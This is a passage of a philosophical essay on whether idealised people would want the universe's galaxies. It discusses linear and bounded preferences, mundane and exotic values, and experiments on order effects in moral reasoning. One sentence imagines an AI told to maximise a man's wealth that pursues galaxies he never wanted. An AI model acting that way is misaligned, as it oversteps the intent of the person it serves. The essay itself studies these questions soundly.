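So far, the argument has been about what Anna thinks is good. But people mostly want things for themselves and their families, and a person might agree with Bostrom about the trillionth life but care very little about it. A simple model shows why even a very weak concern might be enough to make someone want galaxies.

Suppose a woman has wealth W, measured in units that each support one person comfortably. She spends s units on herself and a units on others, so s + a = W, and she chooses the split that maximises

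ln(s) + εa.

The first term is the natural logarithm of what she spends on herself. Each doubling of s adds the same amount, so a thousand extra units mean a lot to her when she is poor and almost nothing when she is rich. The second term is linear, so the last unit she spends on others is worth as much to her as the first. The number ε is the weight she gives to others, and we can make it as small as one millionth.

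One more unit for herself adds 1/s to her satisfaction, and one more unit for others adds ε. She should spend on herself until 1/s falls to ε, which happens when s = 1/ε, or one million units, and give the rest to others.

| Her wealth (units) | Spent on herself | Spent on others | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
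| 10 million | 1 million | 9 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | almost 1 trillion | 99.9999% |

With 100 units, she seems completely selfish, because she wouldn't give up one unless doing so provided more than 10,000 units for other people. With a trillion units and the same values, she gives nearly all of them away. Keeping the whole trillion rather than a million would add only about 14 points to her own satisfaction (ln 10¹² − ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8), while giving away the rest adds almost a million points through her concern for others.

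An equal share of the reachable universe would be far larger than a trillion units. At Bostrom's figure of 10 billion people per star, the 100 billion or more stars in each share could support at least 10²¹ people. With that much wealth, someone whose concern for others was only 10⁻¹⁸ would give away 99.9% of it. So if most people have any linear concern for others, even if it is too weak to affect anything they do now, it would determine how they used nearly all of their galaxies.

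The conclusion depends much more on whether the concern for others is linear than on how strong it is. If the woman's concern for others also has diminishing returns, so that she maximises ln(s) + ε ln(a), she will split her wealth in the same proportions however rich she becomes. With ε at one millionth, she gives others about a millionth of her trillion units. A man who gives a tenth of his income to his church whether he is poor or rich behaves the same way, though he is more generous. If a person's concern for others has an upper limit, as it does on bounded theories of value, the galaxies may not matter to her at all once she reaches it.

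How she weighs her concerns also matters. The model adds them up, so the linear one dominates when she becomes rich. She might instead think it fairer to give each concern a fixed share of her wealth.

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* discusses another possibility, that a total utilitarian, or the utilitarian part of someone with mixed views, might think our universe is too small to be worth much. She would have been willing to trade influence here for influence in universes with far more resources, so she might act as if she had already made the deal. The post notes that she may have various reasons to reject this argument. If she accepts it, though, her other desires could determine what she wants done with the galaxies, even if her utilitarian concern is perfectly linear.

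### Linear preferences that help nobody

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept a general version of the argument from diminishing returns. If people deliberately decide how to use the resources of space, most of them will serve the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. But these preferences need not be altruistic.

Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for him as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself even though he knows they benefit nobody.

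These preferences could push out concern for others completely. Suppose the woman in the model also likes owning galaxies for their own sake, and the pleasure she gets from each unit of resources she puts into her collection is slightly greater than ε. Once she has met her own needs, she gains more from adding to the collection than from helping others, so she puts all her remaining resources into it. Even if she cares 99% as much about helping people as about collecting, she gives them nothing. When two linear preferences compete for the same resources, all of them go to the stronger one, unless helping people comes to require far fewer resources or she can do both with the same galaxy.

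Bostrom gives a reason to think that the value of resources to a selfish person might not level off as fast as ln(s) does. At present, extra money adds less and less to people's welfare once their basic needs are met, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less. But advanced technology might let people use resources to extend their lives and greatly expand their minds, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the benefits must fall off sharply. He thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive long enough to enjoy this. If so, a completely selfish person could have a strong reason to want galaxies.

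Some evidence suggests that the rich already want more wealth than they could use for comfort. Economists had found that households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of them. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) argues that plans for future spending, whether by the savers or their heirs, can't explain how the richest households behave. He concludes that the simplest explanation is that they value wealth for its own sake or for something that owning it gives them, such as power. This makes it harder to assume that people will lose interest in keeping resources for themselves, though it doesn't show that anyone's desire for wealth is linear, and the savers' values hadn't been idealised.

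Competition can also create a demand for galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival has. If the rival feels the same way, each may keep wanting more as long as any galaxies are left. But neither needs a large number, since having ten galaxies to the rival's nine might be just as satisfying as having ten billion to his nine billion. They could both avoid a lot of effort by agreeing on a limit.

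Idealisation might remove some of these desires. Many people would be embarrassed to find that they wanted a billion shrines to themselves, and a procedure that removes unwelcome desires would remove that one. It would be less likely to remove an ideological desire that someone is proud of. A believer may want people to worship his god on every habitable planet, and a conservationist may want every galaxy left untouched. Each may think that twice as many galaxies would make the cause twice as successful, and neither is likely to see wanting more galaxies as a weakness.

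All this makes it hard to predict what share of the people who want galaxies would want them for others' benefit. Few people today have linear preferences on a cosmic scale, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But they also expect reflection and great wealth to give many other people linear preferences of some kind. Their rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, for example, about one in 100 of those who wanted galaxies would be, and the other 99 would want them for other reasons.

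### Whether patient people would gain control

Another argument is that people who care about the distant future will end up with most of the resources, even if few people care about it now. They have a reason to save and invest while others spend, and some may have more children to pass on their values. If patient people start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of it after about 230 years and more than 99% after 500.

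Some economic theory suggests that patient people would invest heavily. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied how people pay for things that benefit everyone when some are more patient than others. He found that in a variety of circumstances, the patient funders invest everything they have for long periods before spending any of it.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines a version of the argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected people with long-term concerns to shape the future and thought that, on the whole, their values would be only modestly worse than his own. Crawford models the spread of values with an equation from evolutionary game theory:

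dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group's share grows if it spreads its values faster than average. Suppose that altruists who care about the long run start as 1% of the population, with a rate of 1.5 a year against 1 for everyone else. They make up over 10% after five years and about 60% after ten. These rates are made up, and the pace depends heavily on them. With a rate of 1.1, the altruists would reach 5% after about 17 years according to the equation, though the figure in Crawford's paper is seven.

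Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the distant future but have values that Christiano would hate. They start as 0.2% of the population and have a rate of 1.8. The altruists grow to just over 20% and then shrink, while the fanatics keep growing.

Fanatics may not spread their values faster for long. Crawford suggests that impartial concern for others naturally appeals to people in peaceful and prosperous times, and that altruists may be better at achieving their goals and more willing to cooperate. But frightened people often turn to simple ideologies with a strong group identity, and fanatics are more willing to seize power by force. Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident about which group would win.

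A patient person also doesn't have to want very much. An order of monks might invest carefully to keep one monastery going for a billion years, but a few stars would be plenty. They would want all the galaxies only if their desires also kept growing with their resources. And if patient people took control by outgrowing everybody else, that would explain who owned the galaxies, but it wouldn't show that most people would want them once idealised.

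Patient people may not have time to accumulate most of the wealth anyway. If permanent decisions about space are made within a few decades, patient people who start with 1% of the wealth will still own only a small share when that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that trade could shift control of distant galaxies to them faster. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years might happily exchange his claim to a distant galaxy for a better house.

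## The view that most people would be content with very little of the universe

Most people would take the house, and on this view they would make the same choice after any amount of careful reflection. They would want long, happy lives for themselves and the people they love, a safe and beautiful Earth, and perhaps a few stars' worth of extra room. They wouldn't give up much to get the other 20 billion galaxies.

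Cleo Nardo, in *Stratified Utopia* (2025), imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than people thought. Nardo likes going to parties at the weekend, and the extra space does nothing for that. Learning that the universe was only a tenth of its supposed size wouldn't spoil the parties either. Nardo calls values like this mundane, and contrasts them with exotic values, such as wanting as much well-being as possible to exist. The two kinds tend to differ in four ways:

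| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A human-sized quantity is enough | Twice the resources are twice as good |
| Time | The near future matters more | All times matter equally |
| Material | Physical people and places matter | A computer simulation would do as well |
| Reach | Ordinary cause and effect | Also cooperation with distant civilisations that nobody will ever meet |

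Resources near Earth can therefore satisfy mundane values almost completely, while satisfying exotic values requires distant galaxies and the far future. The four features don't always go together. For example, Nardo would hate anyone to dismantle a sacred site, even after a million years. His concern extends to the far future but needs hardly any resources.

### People, places and traditions

Some values are tied to one particular thing. A pilgrim who wants to bathe in the Ganges gains nothing from a perfect replica a billion light years away. A father who wants his daughter to be happy doesn't get twice as much of what he wants if somebody creates a second girl just like her. Even if he had full information, it is hard to see which fact would turn his love for her into a wish for more daughters. Bostrom's argument that the trillionth good life is worth as much as the first doesn't apply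 to this love, because the father doesn't value her as one good life among many.

Nardo worries that better knowledge of physics could loosen such attachments, since fundamental physics has no special "here" or "now" and no sharp boundaries around rivers or people. But pilgrims already know that the Ganges carries different water every year, and this doesn't seem to weaken their attachment to it.

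The pilgrim may still have a practical interest in distant galaxies, because if he wants the river to be safe for a billion years, he has to care whether somebody hostile controls everything around it. But he would be satisfied with a reliable guarantee of the river's safety, and wouldn't mind what the galaxies' owners did with the rest of their matter.

### Duties and rights

Other people think morality is mostly about how to treat one another. A woman who believes in keeping her promises doesn't think she should make extra promises just to keep more of them. Likewise, believing in the right to free speech isn't a reason to create more speakers. Principles like these give people no reason to settle an empty galaxy, because it contains nobody to wrong.

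They do apply once anyone lives there. If settlers enslaved people in a distant galaxy, she would think it was as wrong as slavery on Earth. She would probably also think that enslaving a trillion people was worse than enslaving a thousand. MacAskill suspects that any plausible view of this kind needs some substitute for the idea of a good outcome, because otherwise it can't explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people.

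A believer in duties may also care about very large benefits. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that most reasonable views, including non-utilitarian ones, give some weight to the claims of "utility monsters", imaginary creatures that get far more out of each resource than anyone else does. If settling a galaxy would create enormous benefits and violate nobody's rights, she could consistently think it would be a good thing, though she wouldn't think anyone had wronged her by leaving the galaxy empty.

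### Caring less about the far future

A person who discounts the future gives an event less weight the later it happens. At a rate of 2% a year, something 1,000 years away counts for about one 400-millionth as much as the same thing today. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so nobody could use it for at least 2.5 million years. Even at a rate of 0.001% a year, it would count for only about one 72-billionth as much as a galaxy that people could use now. Anyone who discounts at a steady rate, even one that seems very low, will care almost nothing about most of the reachable universe.

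Probably few people would keep a discount rate like this after reflection. Most already refuse to discount in cases like the buried poison that kills a child after 200 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a mistaken discount rate among the errors that could make a civilisation lose most of the value it might have achieved.

Partiality towards one's own family seems more likely to survive. Suppose a grandmother cares half as much about each generation of her descendants as about the one before. After 1,000 years, or about 33 generations, each descendant matters to her about one ten-billionth as much as her own child. She may consider this a normal part of loving her family and see nothing to correct. But if every descendant has two children, each generation is twice as large as the last, so every generation matters equally to her in total. She then has a reason to want room for all of them.

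### Bounded theories of value

On a bounded theory, the value of a future can't exceed some maximum. A simple example is

V(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k),

where x is the number of galaxies that people use well and k sets how quickly the value levels off. The maximum is 1. If k is one galaxy, the results are:

| Galaxies used well | Share of all attainable value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
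| 10 | 99.995% |
| 20 billion | 100%, to thousands of decimal places |

Someone with these values who already had ten galaxies would not risk them to gain all the others if the chance of losing everything was more than about one in 22,000. The size of k matters as much as the existence of a maximum. If k were 20 billion galaxies, ten galaxies would provide less than a billionth of the attainable value, and she would act almost as if her preference were linear.

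One reason to accept a bounded theory is that linear ones seem to imply that reckless gambles are worth taking. In *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the Better Futures series, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives in our solar system, with nature restored and hardly any animal suffering. On a linear theory, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of this utopia. That seems wrong to many people. A defender of the linear theory can say that it would be wrong to take the gamble, but she still has to accept that the gamble is better than the guarantee.

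MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded theories are nevertheless hard to satisfy. They first consider theories that limit the value of the whole universe. If there are huge numbers of aliens, humanity can change that total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so a person with such a theory would value each additional galaxy almost as much as the last.

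Whether humanity's first few galaxies would provide most of the value it could add depends on the curve. Suppose the value of x galaxies is x/(x + 1) and aliens already use a quadrillion galaxies well. Humanity's 20-billionth galaxy would then add almost as much as its first. With the exponential curve and k set to one galaxy, the first ten would still provide 99.995% of the value humanity could add. But if aliens used even a hundred galaxies well, humanity's whole contribution would be worth less than 10⁻⁴³, so someone who held this theory would have hardly any reason to care what happened on Earth.

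To avoid both results, she could limit only the value of the difference that humanity makes. That fits the contented person's outlook better, but she also has to decide how to count bad things. She might give happiness and misery separate limits and subtract the misery score from the happiness score. Suppose people use all 20 billion galaxies and one of them is full of misery. If both scores follow the same curve, the good galaxies score almost 1 and the bad one scores 0.63, which leaves 0.37. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more extreme example, in which misery in one star system out of 10²² removes more than half the attainable value.

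By this standard, ten good galaxies in an otherwise empty universe are far better than 20 billion galaxies of which one is a disaster. A person who is content with ten galaxies for her own purposes could therefore care a great deal about the others, because she would want to make sure nobody created misery there.

She could instead subtract misery from happiness first and apply the curve to the result. The one bad galaxy would then hardly matter, and a wide range of futures would be close to the best. But suppose some number of happy galaxies exactly cancels out a million galaxies of misery, so that the future is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make it a near-best future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find very strange. If there is also no limit to how bad misery can be, extinction could be preferable to a large chance of a wonderful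 future combined with a small chance of a terrible one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few plausible theories of value are easy to satisfy. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly rejects the idea that an upper limit on value would make nearly every likely future either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Both arguments are about which theories of value are plausible, but a person can be content without having a theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set aside views on which some futures can't be compared. An idealised Anna might have no opinion about whether a galaxy of jazz is better than a galaxy of chess, and might not think she needs one.

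### Leaving the stars alone

A person who loves wild places may want the galaxies left as they are. She needs almost none of the universe for herself, but she would see every new settlement as damage. Someone who worries about suffering might also want the galaxies left empty, in case settlers bring suffering with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that on some views of both kinds, widespread settlement would be a catastrophe however fairly people divided the stars.

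The two might respond differently to new information. If the second person learned that all the settlers would be happy, she might drop her objection. The person who loves wild places might not, because happy settlers would still build over the wilderness.

Her preference could also be satiable. A walker might accept a road through a forest the size of a continent but fight to save the last square mile. If her concern for the galaxies works the same way, setting aside a million of them as wilderness might give her nearly everything she wants. If she thinks each dismantled star is as great a loss as the one before, her preference is linear, and she has as much at stake as someone who wants to fill the stars with people.

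Love of nature may not extend to lifeless galaxies. People who protect forests are often protecting the living things in them, such as owls and trees. An idealised conservationist might discover that she had only ever cared about living things, or that she values whatever nobody has interfered with, which would give her a strong preference about nearly all the matter in the universe.

### Barnett's argument about ordinary people

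Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), asks whether a utilitarian should mind if future AI systems don't share human preferences. His answer depends partly on how utilitarian humans are, and he thinks they are not very utilitarian. Few people are total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible to exist. Apart from wanting children, which is becoming less common, most people show no strong desire to add conscious beings to the world. When people do create large numbers of them, it is usually for another purpose, such as food.

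Barnett adds that many common intuitions conflict with total utilitarianism. For example, a utilitarian might want to intervene in wild habitats to make the animals happier, while most people would rather keep the habitats natural. People also want happiness, comfort and wealth mainly for themselves and their families. He expects that if AI systems do what humans want, people will use them mostly to increase their own consumption.

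He doesn't expect reflection to turn most people into utilitarians, because he thinks there are a vast number of ways to reflect and doubts that most of them lead to roughly the same conclusions. A critic can reply that some of the anti-utilitarian intuitions are biases that would lose their force if people were much cleverer and thought for longer. To show this, the critic would have to explain what is mistaken about, for example, loving one's own children more than other people's, which is harder than finding a mistake in ignoring animals' pain because eating meat is convenient.

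Barnett makes a good case that most people wouldn't choose to fill the galaxies with as many happy beings as possible. That doesn't mean they would be content with little, since collectors, believers and other people who aren't utilitarians can want galaxies too.

### Contentment and large numbers

Nardo questions the thought experiment with the larger universe, since people might be content with one galaxy because they don't grasp how much is in the others. People tend to think abstractly about distant things and in detail about nearby ones, so someone who feels nothing about "the universe" might react differently to a real decision about a particular part of it.

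Asking about bad outcomes as well as good ones can help show whether someone's indifference to scale is a considered view. Suppose a woman is no happier about a trillion pleasant lives than about a billion. If she is also no more upset by a trillion people in agony than by a billion, she may be unable to take in the numbers. But if the larger number of victims seems far worse to her, she evidently can respond to scale, and her indifference to extra happy lives looks more like a considered view. Some people also understand large numbers very well and still have modest wishes, such as an astronomer who works with 10²² stars every day but may want only one house.

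People may also be bad at predicting what would satisfy them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the hedonic treadmill, in which someone thinks one more thing would make her life nearly perfect, gets it, and then notices everything else that could be better. Common-sense utopia might look nearly perfect to us but seem only a modest start to the people living in it. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. If such experiences are possible, an ordinary pleasant life may be much further from the best than it seems.

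This is better evidence that people underestimate how good life could be than that they would need galaxies to live such a life. The ecstasy Russell described lasted a few hours and required one other person. If new wants keep replacing satisfied ones, an idealised person might decide to stop pursuing them.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that other civilisations may benefit so little from extra material resources that they have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which could explain why astronomers see no sign of them. But the sky would look the same if there were no other civilisations nearby. And if there were many, a single one that valued each extra galaxy as much as the last might have filled the sky with visible activity, so this explanation requires nearly all of them to be content with little.

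### Holding both kinds of value

Nardo thinks most people have both mundane and exotic values. The woman with a faint linear concern for others, who gave away nearly all of a trillion units, shows why this is a problem for the view that people would be content with little. She would be indifferent to the galaxies that her mundane values didn't need only if she had no exotic value that they could serve.

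How much a weakly held value affects someone's choices depends on the sense in which it is weak. Suppose Anna gets 1 point if all her mundane wishes come true, and she also has a linear wish for happy lives in distant galaxies. If fulfilling that wish in all 20 billion galaxies would add only 0.01 points, she would refuse to risk her home for them unless the danger was below about 1%. But her wish might instead be weak because each galaxy adds only a millionth of a point. All of them together would then add 20,000 points, and she would risk almost anything for them.

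On the first interpretation, each galaxy would matter less to Anna if she learned that there were more of them, because the same 0.01 points would be divided among more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar objection to one method of weighing moral theories. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, this discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded theories to less than a billionth of what it was, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call absurd. Anna could reply that she isn't weighing theories, and that she only ever meant to give this concern a small part of her life. But even then, she would rather somebody used the galaxies well if she had to give up nothing for it.

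Idealisation could also change the mundane values themselves. An AI told to make a man as much money as possible might seek galaxies that he never cared about. People who came to know digital minds as friends might stop thinking that only flesh and blood matters. Rivalry over status would probably have less effect, because people show off with expensive things rather than heavy ones, and distant galaxies would be cheap. Nardo points out that a person's wish to protect her family might make her refuse any kind of reflection that threatened it. Nardo's rough guess is a 45% chance that mundane and exotic values will still require different resources when people divide up the universe.

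In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, one reader expected a lot of people to sympathise with caring about happy beings on the largest scale, but their behaviour might not show it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who care somewhat about things that many others also want for moral reasons, but care more about their selfish projects. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to her own project and at 0.01 if it goes to the shared cause, whoever gives it. Acting alone, none would give anything. But if they all agreed to give one unit, each would lose 1 and gain 10. A thousand people who each used a whole galaxy for themselves could therefore look indifferent to happy lives elsewhere, and still vote for a rule that made them all contribute.

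## Evidence on whether reflection brings people together

The evidence on convergence comes from people who have reflected a little more than usual, because nobody has observed an idealised person. A decisive experiment would make a thousand copies of one person, give them the same facts and arguments in different orders, let them think for ten thousand years, and then compare what they wanted. In practice, researchers can swap the order of two questions, follow a class of students for a term, or ask people who have spent their careers on ethics what they now believe.

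Researchers could come closer to copying Anna by using a language model, which they can restart as often as they like. But a model that reached the same moral view from every starting point might do so because its developers had trained it to express that view. A model whose answer changed with the order of the arguments might be easier to sway than a person. Either result would be worth following up with people, but wouldn't settle what they would do.

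Reflection can change people's minds without bringing them closer together. Suppose 10% of a town's residents want the galaxies left alone, and after a year of discussion 50% do. The chance that two residents picked at random disagree has risen from 18% to 50%. Many studies report only how far average opinion moved, so they don't show whether disagreement grew or shrank.

### The order of moral dilemmas

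In the Switch version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but not to push the man. How differently they judge the two cases depends partly on which one they read first.

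For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and non-academics. The table shows how many in each group rated flipping the switch and pushing the man as equally good or bad.

| Group | Rated the same, Switch first | Rated the same, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
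| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs who specialise or claim competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Judgements about Push are more stable than judgements about Switch. People who see Push first tend to condemn it, and then judge Switch more harshly to match. People who see Switch first tend to accept it, but many still condemn Push afterwards.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Under the Doctrine of the Double Effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also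 included a pair of moral luck cases, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. When the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, against 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. For the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

All the philosophers had read every case before they answered the question about the doctrine, so this looks like path dependence on a very small scale. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them judged the cases first and then chose a principle that justified their judgements.

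A larger experiment in 2015 confirmed the effect on judgements but not on this principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used cases that most of the philosophers would recognise, to give them a good chance of resisting the influence of order. They also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

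When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push the same. When Push came first, 45% did, so the order made the difference for at least a fifth of them. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. The instruction to reflect changed people's answers, since 39% of those who received it rated their two cases the same, against 54% of the rest. But the researchers found no sign that it made the order matter less.

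Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. Other academics showed a similar gap, at 83% and 43%.

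A critic could say that some of these responses are reasonable. Someone who reads that "200 people will be saved" may take it to mean at least 200, which makes the safe option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on such puzzles presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the experts showed the effect too.

This time, the order of the cases made little difference to philosophers' views on the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Of those who saw Switch first, 59% supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw Switch second. Only 66 philosophers were unfamiliar with such research and took part under conditions close to the original experiment, which is too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order affects judgements about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles. The effect on principles may matter more for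 long reflection, because principles shape later judgements.

Other research suggests that the trolley cases are unusual. In the PhilPapers survey of 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered between 50 and 100 questions each, and the organisers checked every pair of questions for an effect of order. Order again affected answers to the trolley pair. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% said they would flip the switch if they answered that question first, compared with 67% if they answered the question about pushing first. But in 9,900 comparisons, only one other effect met the organisers' strict threshold for statistical significance, and they expected about one to do so by chance. They also tested nine other pairs of related questions they had picked out, such as whether God exists and what explains the fine-tuning of the universe, and found no reliable effect in any.

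Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of wording and presentation. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve of this if the question mentioned saving the five than if it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. Philosophers did respond to the wording of a problem like the one about the disaster. Across the five cases, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

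All these experiments recorded quick answers, so they don't show whether people would have given the same ones after a month's thought. They do suggest that order matters most for judgements people don't hold firmly, since opinions about flipping the switch changed much more than opinions about pushing the man. If so, idealised people might agree that torture is wrong whatever order they thought about things in. Few people have a firm opinion about distant galaxies, so the first good argument they hear may influence them a lot.

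The same effect could shape the views of a whole profession. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discusses cases in which the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Many moral philosophers think diverting it is acceptable, and Otsuka wonders whether this is because they first met the looping track alongside the ordinary Switch case. He once showed students a case like Push, followed by a looping version of it, and a majority of those who voted rejected killing the one person in both, though a show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

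Another commenter asked what would happen if philosophers learned how the order had affected them and could then reconsider. That would test whether a better-informed person can correct for path dependence. Schwitzgebel didn't know. He thought the information might well weaken the effect, but could also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even stable answers might be wrong.

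### What philosophers believe after years of study

Moral philosophers still disagree about the main theories in their field after decades of careful thought, which suggests that this much reflection isn't enough to bring people together. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. On whether there are objective moral facts, 62% favoured moral realism, the view that there are, and 26% favoured anti-realism.

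An earlier round of the survey in 2009 makes it possible to look for change. The next table compares the answers of philosophers at similar sets of leading departments in the two years, and also the answers of individuals who took part both times. It counts only people who chose a single answer.

| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
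|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |

None of the three ethical theories gained ground on the others as a winning scientific theory would. Moral realism became slightly more popular. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the largest change was a move away from consequentialism, but part of that may be because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to choose several answers.

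Eleven years is very short compared with the thousands of years in some idealisation procedures. Philosophers also have a professional reason to disagree, because it is easier to publish an objection to a theory than a paper agreeing with it. People who accept different theories may still agree about what to do. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles, and that their defenders have been working towards the same theory.

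There is more agreement on some particular questions. In the same survey, 82% of those who answered thought that abortion in the first three months is permissible, 75% thought that capital punishment is not, and 77% said they would not enter a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. Reflection might explain this agreement, but so might the fact that most respondents were educated people from a few rich countries. Who enters a field also affects what its members believe. Among philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many of the believers were probably religious before they chose the subject. The survey mainly covers philosophers who publish in English, and only 23% of those invited completed it.

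48% of philosophers thought it acceptable to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. They were also divided on questions that matter more for the use of galaxies. When the survey asked which kinds of being are conscious, 39% included future AI systems and 27% excluded them. 54% thought that a person would die if her brain were replaced with a digital copy, and 28% thought that she would survive. A philosopher who thinks she would die could regard a galaxy of uploaded people as containing only imitations of people who had died.

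Most philosophers (70% to 19%) thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, so they don't generally treat disagreement as a sign that someone has reasoned badly.

### What arguments and discussion do to people

Philosophers might be unusually stubborn, so people new to a moral argument are a useful comparison. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at what the students bought on campus.

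Before the class, 52% of the main food purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. This effect is stronger than earlier research suggested. Schwitzgebel's earlier draft review, also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations. Together they suggested no overall effect on behaviour, though he thought the evidence too limited to support a conclusion.

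It is less clear what changed the students' minds. It could have been the argument, the video or the teaching assistants. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, and showed half of them a campaign video with footage of factory farms. Meat purchases fell again.

The first study also shows why a change of opinion shouldn't count as convergence. Among students who had studied charity, 29% agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 43% of those who had studied meat. If we count everyone who didn't agree as one side, two students picked at random would be on different sides 41% of the time in the charity group and 49% of the time in the meat group. The class on meat persuaded some students, but most still didn't agree, so it left the group more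 evenly divided. Further classes might have persuaded a large majority, or only the students who were already open to persuasion.

The lesson was also one-sided. According to Scientific American, the researchers chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are changeable and partly because there is broad agreement in the ethics literature that eating less of it is good. Students who read an equally skilful defence of farming might have moved the other way. To learn whether reflection leads people to the same views, researchers would have to give them the best arguments on both sides, vary the order, and follow them for much longer.

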